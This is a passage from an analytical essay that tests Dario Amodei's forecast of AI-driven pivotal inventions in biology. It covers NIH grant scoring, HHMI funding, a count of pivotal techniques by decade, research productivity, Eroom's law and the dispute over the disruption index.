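Fang and colleagues also measured how well the scores separated the more-cited half of the grants from the less-cited half. When one grant was picked at random from each half, the more-cited grant had the better score about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They proposed that reviewers identify the best 20 percent of applications and that the NIH then choose among them by lottery or according to its own priorities.

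The two analyses are compatible. In the reanalysis, a difference of one percentile point corresponded to about 10 citations on average, but predictions for individual grants were off by around 600. Small average differences add up over thousands of grants, so scores can improve a large portfolio even though they predict the result of any one project poorly. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that panels can recognise the top 2 percent and the weak applications, but cannot rank those between 2 and 20 percent, where the NIH's funding cutoff usually falls. It adds that success at the very top may partly reflect fame, which could bring a scientist both better scores and more citations.

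By Fang and colleagues' figures, if the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, it would have lost 42 percent of the more-cited half. A random cut of the same size would have lost 50 percent. The NIH therefore could not have cut half the money without losing a large part of the successful work.

Citations are an imperfect measure of merit, and neither analysis shows what rejected applicants would have achieved. But expert judgement is not a much clearer standard. Adam Eyre-Walker and Nina Stoletzki examined more than 6,000 papers that experts had assessed after publication and found that the experts often disagreed about merit (reported in Popular Science's *Scientists Are Bad At Identifying Important Science, Study Finds*).

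### Choosing people instead of projects

Funders can also select promising scientists and let them decide what to work on, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does. During the period that Azoulay and colleagues studied, it typically appointed investigators for five years and let them change direction freely. It was lenient at the first review and funded investigators for two more years if it did not renew their appointments. NIH grants usually supported a defined project and were harder to renew after a failure.

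Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators, appointed from 1993 to 1995, with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on NIH funding. They excluded 49 people with no good counterpart in the other group, gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators, and compared how each group's output changed after the appointments. By their preferred estimate, the Howard Hughes award raised the number of papers by 39 percent and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent.

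The investigators also failed more often. They published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment. Their topics were newer, which suggests that they were taking more risks. NIH panels gave their proposals worse scores than they gave the prize winners' proposals.

The 96 percent estimate may be too high. Nintil notes that before the award the investigators already had 2.28 times as many top-1-percent papers as the comparison group, so the institute may have chosen people who would have pulled further ahead anyway. Azoulay and colleagues could adjust only for observable differences. Their simpler before-and-after comparison, which does not reweight the prize winners, gives a gain of about 44 percent. The investigators also had generous budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists.

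The comparison still partly supports Amodei's emphasis on talent. A funder can pick a group of scientists who will have far more hits than most, and freedom probably helps them. But the funder will find it much harder to predict which project will be the hit or, given the random-impact rule, when it will come.

### What a 40 percent smaller budget would have cut

In a 2025 article in *Science*, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat tested whether the lowest-priority research was dispensable by asking what would have happened if the NIH had been 40 percent smaller from 1980 to 2007. The Trump administration had proposed a cut of about that size, from roughly $48 billion in 2025 to $27 billion in 2026, according to ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). Congress had shown no desire to make the cut when the *Science*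 article came out in September, according to Fierce Biotech.

Timmer (2025) explains the method in *Study*. The economists used the priority scores of the grants from those years to identify which ones would have gone unfunded if each NIH institute had lost 40 percent of its budget and still funded applications in order of score. They then searched the patents of 557 drugs that regulators approved between 2000 and 2023 for links to these "at-risk" grants. All the drugs were small molecules of the kind that usually come as pills.

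| Link to the NIH in a drug's patents | Any NIH grant | At-risk grant |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges NIH funding | 40 drugs (7%) | 14 drugs (2.5%) |
| Cites at least one NIH-funded paper | 331 drugs (59%) | 286 drugs (51%) |
| NIH-funded papers make up at least a quarter of citations | just over 35% | 65 drugs (12%) |

Drugs linked to at-risk grants include Gleevec and the HIV medicine Truvada. According to Times Higher Education, the linked drugs were no less valuable than the others. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* also reports no evidence that work with these links was of lower quality.

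The 51 percent figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because a patent can cite many papers and needs only one from an at-risk grant to count. If each NIH-funded paper had a 40 percent chance of coming from an at-risk grant, a patent citing four such papers would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one. The actual proportion was 286 out of 331, or 86 percent. This is roughly what one would expect if low-scoring grants were about as useful to drug developers as high-scoring ones. The direct links are also consistent with this, at 14 out of 40, or 35 percent, although the numbers are small.

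A link does not prove that a drug needed the grant. According to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*, the economists acknowledge that a patent may cite a paper for many reasons, so they added the stricter test of a quarter of all citations. Another funder might also have paid for some of the work. Azoulay told Fierce Biotech that people should take the analysis "seriously, even if they don't take it literally".

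The study also leaves out vaccines, gene and cell therapies, diagnostic tests, surgical techniques and any grant after 2007, according to Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025). It traces only one step back from a patent, so it misses long chains of research. For example, the patents on the first CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease would not lead back to Francisco Mojica's work on CRISPR in 1992. A smaller NIH would also have trained fewer scientists. These omissions matter particularly for pivotal inventions, which often reach patients through many intermediate steps.

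The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a 10 percent cut in NIH funding would lead to about two fewer new drugs a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Science, Innovation, and the National Institutes of Health*. Regulators approved about 36 a year in the 2010s by the count above, so the loss would be around 6 percent. That is smaller than the cut, perhaps because the least useful work would go first or because companies would fill some of the gap. But if 98 percent of the budget achieved nothing and funders knew which 98 percent, they could cut 10 percent without losing any drugs.

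### Hindsight and targeting

Money spent on failed research is wasted only if someone could have predicted the failure. A venture capital fund may earn most of its profit from a handful of companies, but its managers cannot know in advance which ones. The think tank IFP likewise describes science funding as an investment portfolio, and cites the difficulty that Katalin Karikó, a pioneer of mRNA, had in pursuing her research.

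If a selection method keeps a fraction *k* of projects, all of equal cost, and these include a fraction *h* of the eventual successes, the number of successes per dollar rises by a factor of *h*/*k*. For the NIH scores in Fang and colleagues' data, keeping half the grants gives a factor of 0.58/0.5, or 1.16. Li and Agha's results for the very best scores suggest a factor of about two for top papers. A tenfold gain would require something like keeping one project in 20 while retaining at least half of the successes. It would also require enough good new projects to absorb the money saved.

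To do this, an AI system would have to recognise ideas like Capecchi's, which a panel of experts had unanimously dismissed. Predicting citations would not be enough, since that could favour fashionable topics. The system would also have little data to learn from. The NIH knows how the projects it funded turned out, but not how they would have turned out without funding, and it seldom gives outsiders access to its scores. Even a very intelligent system may be unable to foresee some failures from a proposal, because they depend on facts about cells that nobody has measured yet.

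AI could also lower the cost of failed projects, so that researchers could test many more ideas without having to predict which would work. Nintil describes a mathematical model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which the best way to find breakthroughs is to start many projects and stop the unpromising ones early. Nintil objects that scientists would not propose long projects if they expected to lose their funding halfway. AI systems have no careers to protect, but they would still need a way to judge when to stop a project. The Howard Hughes investigators began to outperform the comparison group only four to five years after their appointment, so a funder who judged them after two years would have seen no advantage.

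## How often has biology produced a pivotal invention?

Amodei gives examples of pivotal inventions but does not count them, so his estimate of about one a year has no list behind it. A list needs a rule for what belongs on it. The rule used here has two parts:

- Biologists in several branches of the subject use the technique, or used it until something better replaced it.
- It made later work possible that nobody could have done with the tools of the time.

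An invention can be popular without being pivotal. In 1951 Oliver Lowry published a way to measure how much protein a sample contains, and by 1990 other papers had cited it 205,000 times, according to *Towards an explanatory and computational theory of scientific discovery* (2009). Another method, published by Marion Bradford in 1976, had 157,683 citations when Times Higher Education's *One of most cited papers ever ‘was just my grad school work’* appeared. Both methods save a lot of trouble, but neither is pivotal because a biologist without one could use the other.

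The table covers only techniques; ideas come later. The dates marked † come from Krauss (2026), *Discovery tools*, a study of the methods behind Nobel Prizes. The other dates are when the people named first published or demonstrated the technique. The last column marks 16 techniques that meet a stricter test, which is that laboratories in most branches of biology now use them routinely.

| Year | Invention | What it lets biologists do | Shown by | Routine |
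|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1665 | Light microscope | See cells | Hooke | Yes |
| 1881 | Solid culture media | Grow one kind of microbe by itself | Koch | Yes |
| 1907 | Animal cell culture | Keep cells alive outside the body | Harrison | Yes |
| 1912† | X-ray diffraction | Work out the structure of molecules | von Laue | |
| 1923 | Radioactive tracers | Follow a substance through an organism | Hevesy | |
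| 1924† | Ultracentrifuge | Separate particles by spinning them | Svedberg | Yes |
| 1925† | Modern statistics | Tell real effects from chance | Fisher | Yes |
| 1930† | Electrophoresis | Separate molecules with an electric field | Tiselius | Yes |
| 1933† | Electron microscope | See viruses and the insides of cells | Ruska | |
| 1941† | Partition chromatography | Separate the substances in a mixture | Martin, Synge | Yes |
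| 1946† | Nuclear magnetic resonance | Study molecules in solution | Bloch, Purcell | |
| 1955 | Protein sequencing | Read the order of a protein's building blocks | Sanger | |
| 1959 | Radioimmunoassay | Measure traces of hormones in blood | Yalow, Berson | |
| 1969 | Fluorescent cell sorting | Pick out one type of cell | Herzenberg | |
| 1970 | Restriction enzymes | Cut DNA at chosen sequences | Smith | |
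| 1970 | Reverse transcriptase | Copy RNA into DNA | Temin, Baltimore | |
| 1973 | Recombinant DNA | Move genes between organisms | Cohen, Boyer | Yes |
| 1975 | Monoclonal antibodies | Make unlimited amounts of one antibody | Köhler, Milstein | Yes |
| 1976 | Patch clamp | Record from a single channel in a cell membrane | Neher, Sakmann | |
| 1977 | DNA sequencing | Read genes | Sanger, Maxam, Gilbert | Yes |
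| 1981 | Modern DNA synthesis | Write short pieces of DNA | Beaucage, Caruthers | Yes |
| 1984 | Cryo-electron microscopy | See frozen molecules in a near-natural state | Dubochet | |
| 1985† | PCR | Copy a piece of DNA millions of times | Mullis | Yes |
| 1986 | Atomic force microscope | Feel the shape of a surface | Binnig, Quate, Gerber | |
| 1987 | Gene targeting in stem cells | Breed mice without a chosen gene | Capecchi, Smithies | |
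| 1988 | Mass spectrometry of proteins | Identify proteins by weight | Fenn, Tanaka, Hillenkamp | |
| 1990 | BLAST | Search databases for similar sequences | Altschul | Yes |
| 1994 | Green fluorescent protein | Make chosen proteins glow in living cells | Chalfie | Yes |
| 1995 | DNA microarrays | Measure thousands of genes' activity at once | Schena, Brown | |
| 1998 | RNA interference | Silence a gene without editing it | Fire, Mello | |
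| 2000 | Super-resolution microscopy | See details too fine for ordinary light microscopes | Hell | |
| 2005 | Next-generation sequencing | Read whole genomes cheaply | 454 Life Sciences, Church | Yes |
| 2005 | Optogenetics | Switch neurons on with light | Boyden, Deisseroth | |
| 2006 | Reprogrammed stem cells | Turn adult cells back into stem cells | Takahashi, Yamanaka | |
| 2009 | Single-cell RNA sequencing | See which genes are active in one cell | Tang | |
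| 2012 | CRISPR gene editing | Change a chosen gene easily | Doudna, Charpentier | Yes |
| 2020 | Protein structure prediction | Estimate a protein's shape from its sequence | DeepMind | |

That makes 37 inventions. Biologists would disagree about several of them, and the last is open to question because AlphaFold predicts structures instead of measuring them.

### The rate, and how far it moves

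| Period | All inventions | Per year | Routine only | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1665–1899 | 2 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 1900–1949 | 9 | 0.18 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 1950–1969 | 3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1970–1989 | 12 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 1990–2009 | 9 | 0.45 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 2010–2025 | 2 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.06 |

Biology produced 21 of these inventions between 1970 and 2009, or about one every two years. It produced few in the 1950s and 1960s, but biologists still made great progress in those decades. They found the structure of DNA and deciphered the genetic code, largely with older tools such as X-ray diffraction and radioactive tracers.

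A looser rule raises the rate quickly. Suppose a technique also counts if it transformed only one branch of biology or medicine. It would take 19 more inventions to bring the total for 1970–2009 to 40, and they are easy to find:

- **Imaging:** magnetic resonance imaging, or MRI (1973), practical confocal microscopes (1987), two-photon microscopes and functional MRI of the brain (both 1990), and light-sheet microscopes (2004).
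- **Detecting and handling molecules:** Southern blotting for DNA (1975), western blotting for proteins (1979), optical tweezers (1987), a test in yeast for which proteins bind to each other (1989), click chemistry for joining molecules (2001), and Hi-C, which maps how DNA folds (2009).
- **Changing genes and proteins:** site-directed mutagenesis (1978), phage display (1985), directed evolution of enzymes (1993), the gene editors called zinc-finger nucleases (1996), and chemically modified mRNA (2005).
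- **Cells and embryos:** in vitro fertilisation (1978), embryonic stem cells (1981), and organoids, which are miniature organs grown from stem cells (2009).

The count has no natural upper limit. Scientists have published more than 100 methods of single-cell sequencing, which the table treats as one invention.

Stricter criteria for a pivotal invention give much lower rates. Krauss identifies ten tools that each led to at least four later Nobel-winning discoveries. They date from 1912 to 1985, which is about one every seven years across all of science. The list involved some judgment, since Krauss chose PCR over the particle detector partly to include a recent example. According to *Role of Mathematics in Physical Sciences*, the physicist Freeman Dyson counted about twenty tool-driven revolutions in 500 years, most of them in biology and astronomy.

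Chance adds to the uncertainty. If inventions arrive independently at a steady average rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. If the expected number is 40, the standard deviation is about 6, so a count of 40 in 40 years is consistent with a true rate of roughly 0.7 to 1.4 a year.

| Rule, applied to 1970–2009 | Count | Per year | True rates that fit (95% interval) |
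|---|---|---|---|
| Routine in most of biology | 8 | 0.20 | 0.09–0.39 |
| Important in several branches | 21 | 0.53 | 0.32–0.80 |
| Important in at least one branch | 40 | 1.00 | 0.71–1.36 |

The real uncertainty is wider because inventions are not independent. Restriction enzymes, for example, led to recombinant DNA within three years. The choice of rule still affects the count more than chance does, changing it fivefold.

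### Do Amodei's two figures agree?

The loosest of the three rules gives one invention a year for 1970–2009 and a total of at least 56, which fits the "mid double digits" that Amodei mentioned on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Applying this rule before 1970 and after 2009 as well would raise the total, which could plausibly reach the low triple digits.

Under the main rule, the total of 37 is a little low for "mid double digits". The recent rate is only about one every two years, which is closer to the "few discoveries per decade" that Amodei also mentions.

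It is misleading to take the rate of invention from a long list and the idea of importance from a short one. The rate of one a year includes light-sheet microscopes, which have not changed biology as much as CRISPR has. Amodei asks readers to imagine what "10 CRISPR's and 50 CAR-T's" would achieve. If the eight routine techniques from 1970–2009 are in CRISPR's class, such techniques appeared about once every five years. Ten more would take about 50 years at that rate, which matches the lower end of the 50 to 100 years that he expects AI to compress. A tenfold increase would then mean two a year.

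### Comparison with other lists

About two thirds of the inventions in the table led to a Nobel Prize. The exceptions include cell sorting, DNA synthesis and BLAST. Krauss classifies 149 of the 533 discoveries that won science Nobels from 1901 to 2022 as methods or tools, which is 1.2 a year across all the sciences. One pivotal invention a year in biology alone would nearly equal that. But the Nobel committees can honour only a few discoveries each year, so the prizes set a standard of importance but are a poor measure of how the rate has changed.

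Citation rankings are less useful for this purpose. Based on a 2014 calculation by *Nature*, reported by Times Higher Education, about one in 4,000 papers in the Web of Science had 1,000 citations or more. Those papers include everyday procedures like Bradford's as well as pivotal inventions. In 2025 *Nature* ranked the 25 most-cited papers of the 21st century. The four described in the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars* are three AI papers and a guideline for reporting reviews of medical evidence. Methods do well in such rankings, but they don't necessarily come from biology.

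Each year since 2007, the journal *Nature Methods* has named a Method of the Year, a technique that its editors think has enabled major recent advances in the life sciences. Seven of the 19 winners up to 2025 are in the table. They include all of the first four (next-generation sequencing, super-resolution microscopy, reprogrammed stem cells and optogenetics) but only three of the 15 since. Perhaps the editors began with a backlog of obvious winners, or it may be too early to tell which recent winners will prove pivotal. The award cannot measure how often pivotal methods appear, because it goes to one method every year.

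### Why so many of them are tools

A better way to copy DNA helps almost everyone who works with genes, whereas a finding about one protein mainly helps the people who study that protein. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, McCarty writes that the United States has more than 500,000 life-science researchers and estimates that making PCR, gene cloning or CRISPR just 10 percent faster could save them millions of hours a year. A new tool that saved each of them ten hours would save 5 million hours in total, or roughly 2,500 years of full-time work.

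Tools also accumulate. *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* finds that scientists have never completely abandoned a major method used across fields. Researchers can therefore combine each new method with older ones. Next-generation sequencing, for instance, made single-cell sequencing and Hi-C practical.

Much of a tool's value comes from improvements after its invention, which a count of inventions misses. McCarty notes that the price of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. The table has only one new entry for whole-genome sequencing in that period. Many engineers and companies contributed to the fall in price, and a theory of progress based only on first inventions would leave out most of their work.

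Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, makes a stronger case for tools. The study covers 761 major discoveries, of which 533 won Nobel Prizes and 228 come from seven books that rank the greatest scientists or discoveries. Statistical methods played a part in 62 percent of them, and all required some "sophisticated" method or instrument. However, the definition includes mathematics, so almost any modern discovery would qualify. The result shows that scientists need tools, which few people doubt, but not that a new tool triggered each discovery. *Predictable serendipity* comes closer to showing that, because it traces discoveries usually credited to luck back to new tools.

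Sydney Brenner's ranking of techniques, discoveries and ideas, which Amodei cites, was originally more cautious. In *Life sentences*, Brenner (2002) traced it to his notes for a talk in Basel on 20 March 1980. The notes say that progress depends on "the interplay of techniques, discoveries and new ideas", probably in decreasing order of importance. *Nature*'s report of the talk left out the word "interplay", and the shorter version became famous. Brenner's task was to look back on the 1970s, the decade of gene cloning and DNA sequencing, so his emphasis on techniques is not surprising.

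In the same talk, Brenner mentioned young biologists' worry that resources and logistics mattered more than ingenuity in some areas. If they were right, powerful new tools could make later progress depend less on talent, which complicates Amodei's second premise.

Some of the most important advances in biology were ideas. Darwin and Wallace arrived at natural selection without an experiment, as Krauss notes, and without a new instrument. Germ theory, the idea that microbes cause infectious disease, transformed surgery and public health. It also shows the interplay Brenner had in mind. Microscopes had revealed microbes two centuries earlier, the theory gave researchers a reason to isolate them, and Koch's solid media then let them identify which microbes caused particular diseases.

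Adding natural selection, germ theory, cell theory, Mendel's laws, the structure of DNA and the genetic code would raise the total from 37 to 43. All six date from before 1970, so the rate for 1970–2009 would stay the same. If those decades also produced ideas this important, they are harder to identify than the tools invented then.

### Recognition lag

The table has only two inventions from 2010 to 2025. If the rate of the previous 40 years had continued, it would have about eight, and there would be only about a 1 percent chance of seeing two or fewer. Invention may have slowed, but it may also take years for people to agree that something was pivotal. Six more inventions from this period would bring the rate back to one every two years, and the Method of the Year winners include plenty of candidates, such as techniques that map gene activity across a slice of tissue.

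Prizes give a rough measure of this recognition lag. The time from discovery to Nobel Prize now averages around 20 years, according to *Interdisciplinarity* (2018). *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, 2014) found that the wait was growing in every field, though most slowly in medicine. For the nine prize-winning tools among Krauss's top ten, the median wait was 10 years.

These gaps between invention and award don't always reflect how long an invention took to become useful. Ernst Ruska built an electron microscope in 1933 and received the Nobel Prize 53 years later, in 1986. Biologists had relied on electron microscopes for decades by then, so the prize date greatly exaggerates the lag. The gap for PCR was eight years, from 1985 to 1993. Cryo-electron microscopy dates from 1984 and became Method of the Year in 2015, but much of that delay was spent developing the detectors and software it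 needed to show molecules in near-atomic detail.

The Nobel Prize for CRISPR also took eight years, from 2012 to 2020. *Nature Methods* had chosen gene editing as its Method of the Year for 2011, but for older tools that CRISPR soon overtook. The editors were right about the field before they could have known which tool would matter most.

These delays affect how soon anyone could confirm Amodei's prediction. Suppose powerful AI immediately raised the rate from one invention every two years to five a year. After ten years, biology would have 50 new pivotal inventions instead of five. People would have recognised 30 of them by then if general agreement took four years, the median wait for the seven Method of the Year winners in the table, and none if it took ten. Counts of Nobel Prizes and Method of the Year winners would never rise tenfold, because both awards have a fixed number of places.

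Early adoption would be a faster sign. Laboratories around the world were using CRISPR within about two years of the 2012 paper. If techniques as important as CRISPR began to arrive twice a year instead of once every five years, about six would appear in three years. At the old rate, the chance of four or more in that time is below 1 percent, so a tenfold rise would be easy to detect.

A doubling of the rate could go unnoticed for much longer. At one pivotal invention every two years, biologists should expect five in a decade, but they would get nine or more by chance about 7 percent of the time. At twice that rate, they should expect ten, but they would get eight or fewer a third of the time.

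## Have more researchers brought more breakthroughs in the past?

Amodei's second premise, that talent limits the rate of pivotal inventions, can be partly tested against the past, because the world has far more researchers than it used to. Publications on cancer grew 3.5-fold between 1975 and 2006, and the drug industry's research effort grew about ninefold between 1970 and 2014, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). At those rates, biomedical research would have grown two- to threefold from 1980 to 2000. The list has 12 pivotal inventions from 1970–1989. If inventions had kept pace with research, it would have about 27 to 33 from 1990–2009, but it has only nine.

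The list is an imperfect guide because it includes only techniques used in several branches of biology, and such wide use may have become harder to achieve as the branches specialised. The rate of invention roughly tripled between the first half of the 20th century and the 1970s and 1980s, so the growth of science may have helped at that stage. But there is no sign that more researchers brought proportionally more pivotal inventions after 1990.

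The extra researchers may still have contributed as much as earlier researchers would have on the same, harder problems. In that case, progress would have slowed without them, and a sudden tenfold increase in effort could speed it up, at least for a while.

### How much progress each researcher produces

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, the four economists behind *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tried to measure how productive research has been. The *American Economic Review* published their article in 2020. They define research productivity as

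research productivity = rate of progress ÷ number of effective researchers

For most of their cases, the number of effective researchers is research spending divided by the average pay of a highly educated worker. If pay is $100,000 a year, spending of $1 billion counts as 10,000 effective researchers, even if some of it went on equipment. If raising crop yields by 2 percent a year once took 1,000 effective researchers and now takes 4,000, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level.

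| Area and period | Measure of progress | Effort rose by a factor of | Productivity fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | Growth in productivity | 23 | 41 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | 18 | 18 |
| Corn seed, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield | 23 | 52 |
| Wheat seed, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield | 6 | 12 |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | Number approved | 9 | 5 |
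| Cancer, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 14 | 5 |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 24 | 25 |

For the whole economy, progress means growth in total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. Research productivity by this measure fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Most of that fall comes from the rise in research effort, since growth itself fell by less than half.

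How much research productivity has changed depends on which research counts as relevant. For chips, it fell between 8-fold and about 350-fold, depending on which companies' spending is included. For cotton, it fell almost fourfold if only research on seeds counts, but rose if research on pests and weeds counts too.

Other data show a similar pattern with more exceptions. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy describes studies that found falling research productivity among companies in Germany and China, and in machine learning. Results for individual Japanese industries were mixed. Clancy also considers the objection that research now has other goals, such as making crops resistant to drought. It does, but this would explain the figures for corn only if the share of research aimed at higher yields had dropped by 83 to 95 percent.

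A more serious problem is that most of these figures measure progress as a percentage. Clancy gives the example of cooks who invent one recipe a year. That is growth of 10 percent when there are 10 recipes but only 1 percent when there are 100, even though the cooks are just as inventive. The choice of unit makes an enormous difference for chips. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million, so each researcher added far more transistors at the end than at the beginning.

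Clancy replies that researchers' tools improve as the economy grows, so in standard growth models a constant number of researchers does produce constant percentage growth. But Amodei's claim is about the number of inventions. The medical figures are a better test of it because they count drugs and years of life instead of percentages.

The returns to cancer research have also declined. In 1985, each published clinical trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. For breast cancer, it fell from about 16 to less than one.

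These numbers have weaknesses. Bloom and colleagues used publications to measure effort on each disease, and scientists may publish more papers without doing more research. Cancer research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 if all cancer publications are counted, not just clinical trials. It also rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so discoveries in a field can become easier for a time. The cancer data end in 2006, before CAR-T therapy reached the market.

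### Do new fields make discovery easy again?

The new fields opened by pivotal inventions do not seem to have stopped the overall decline in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues use a series of technologies, from steam power to gene editing, to consider whether productivity could fall within each field but stay constant overall, because new fields keep appearing in which nobody has yet made the easy discoveries. But they find a 41-fold fall across the whole economy, even with the gains from new fields included.

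They acknowledge a gap in this argument, which is that almost all the extra researchers may have worked on improving existing products while the number trying to create new ones stayed the same. They think this is unlikely because no growth model they know of explains why it would happen in a growing population.

Biology may be an exception. NIH reviewers advised Capecchi to drop gene targeting, and Amodei describes many successful projects as scrappy afterthoughts. If funders mostly spent their growing budgets on safer work, the number of people attempting pivotal inventions may have grown much more slowly than the number of biologists. History would then offer little evidence about what happens when many more researchers attempt them, as Amodei imagines AI systems doing.

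### Eroom's law

The best-known example of falling research productivity in medicine is Eroom's law. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of drug industry research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold, according to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. That is equivalent to halving every nine years. The ratio fell because spending per approved drug rose, not because fewer drugs were approved.

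The fall coincided with huge improvements in research tools. DNA sequencing, X-ray crystallography, automated testing of chemicals and computer-aided drug design arrived, spread widely or became much cheaper between 1950 and 2010. This is a problem for Amodei's fourth premise, that new treatments will keep up once pivotal inventions exist. The tools did not make drugs cheaper to develop, though they may have prevented a steeper fall.

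The trend has improved since about 2010. Drug approvals, previously 20 to 30 a year, have roughly doubled. Scannell calls the improvement in productivity modest compared with the earlier fall, and notes that each new drug now suits fewer patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases. Many of these diseases have a simple genetic cause, and modern genetics helps researchers find the patients who share it. So DNA sequencing, a pivotal invention, probably contributed to the recovery, but more than 30 years after its introduction.

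Eroom's law leaves out a great deal:

- It counts a drug that barely improves on existing ones the same as a drug that transforms treatment.
- It treats an approval today as equivalent to one in the 1960s, although the requirements have changed.
- It excludes public research spending, such as the NIH budget.
- It does not measure how much patients benefit, which can take decades to become clear as doctors learn how best to use a drug.

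Scannell's main explanation is that past success makes further success harder. When a patent expires, other companies can sell a generic version of the drug, often for about a tenth of the price. Generics have grown from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90 percent now. A new drug has to be better than these to be worth its price, so companies turn to diseases that have been hard to treat, such as advanced Alzheimer's. For many of those diseases, laboratory tests are also poor at predicting which drugs will work in people.

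Some productive methods also became unacceptable. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors tested new drugs on patients in ways that would horrify people today. AI could not and should not bring back faster research of that kind.

### The disruption index

Economic and medical data measure the results of research. The disruption index, also called the CD index, instead uses citations to estimate whether a paper changed the direction of its field. If later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, the index treats that older work as obsolete. The formula is

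index = (*F* − *B*) ÷ (*F* + *B* + *R*)

*F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. *B* is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. Researchers usually count citations over five years.

Suppose 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both it and its references, and 20 cite only its references. The index is (30 − 10) ÷ 60, or about 0.33. It ranges from −1, for a paper that later authors always cite together with its predecessors, to 1, for a paper that completely displaces them.

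*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) applied the index to 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. The average for papers fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. In the life sciences, most of the decline came before about 1980. The average for drug and medical patents fell by more than 90 percent after 1980.

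The number of highly disruptive papers, however, stayed nearly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. This matters more for Amodei's claim than the average does. It suggests that the growth of science added many ordinary papers but few that changed a field's direction.

A tool that makes existing research more useful can also be pivotal even if the paper introducing it gets a low score. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, but David Baltimore's 1970 paper on reverse transcriptase, one of the 37 inventions on the list, scores −0.55. The index classes Baltimore's paper as strongly consolidating because later authors kept citing the earlier work along with it.

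### The dispute over missing references

A paper with no recorded references scores 1 if anyone cites it, because *B* and *R* are both zero. In the example above, deleting the paper's references from the database would raise its score from 0.33 to 1.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that such errors produced most of the decline. They found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of exactly 1, which a software bug had hidden from the charts in the 2023 article. Many had no recorded references. They checked the original documents for random samples of 100 of these papers and 100 of these patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references.

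The average score fell as these entries became less common, probably because databases improved. When Holst and colleagues removed everything with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. That test is rather severe, since it also removes papers that may have earned their score of 1.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply that many of the suspicious entries come from a free database their critics used for much of the analysis. They classify a fifth of the critics' sample as non-research material, including obituaries, book reviews and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers the critics checked by hand, 48 were also in the database used by the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

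They also repeated the analysis excluding papers with no references, and the average paper's disruptiveness still fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' own statistical adjustment to the original data, the index still fell by 0.082, close to the difference between an average paper (0.04) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

The decline is real but much smaller than the original charts suggested. The adjusted fall of 0.082 is less than a quarter of the unadjusted fall in the physical sciences. The adjustment allows for changes in citation habits as well as missing references, so missing references do not explain the whole difference.

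*Nature* published the criticism and the reply on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. The critics' title, now more cautious, said that errors in the data "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led their research, told Vrije Universiteit Brussel that the correction does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

Even with perfect data, the index would be hard to compare across decades. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that it falls simply because scientists publish more. A paper with 50 references gives later authors more chances to cite one of them than a paper with 10, which raises *B* and *R*. The Economist reports that, after a correction for this, disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption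 index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the index altogether.

For the same reasons, it is uncertain whether the number of highly disruptive works has stayed nearly constant. If missing references inflated the count in earlier decades, the number of papers that really were disruptive could have risen while the measured total stayed the same. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has increased since 1980, especially in information technology.

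Park and colleagues also present evidence that does not use citations. Titles contain a smaller proportion of distinct words than they once did, and verbs such as "produce" and "determine" have given way to verbs such as "improve" and "enhance". The change in verbs is suggestive, but the proportion of distinct words is weaker evidence because it tends to fall whenever the number of titles grows, as authors reuse the same words.

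### Evidence from Nobel Prizes

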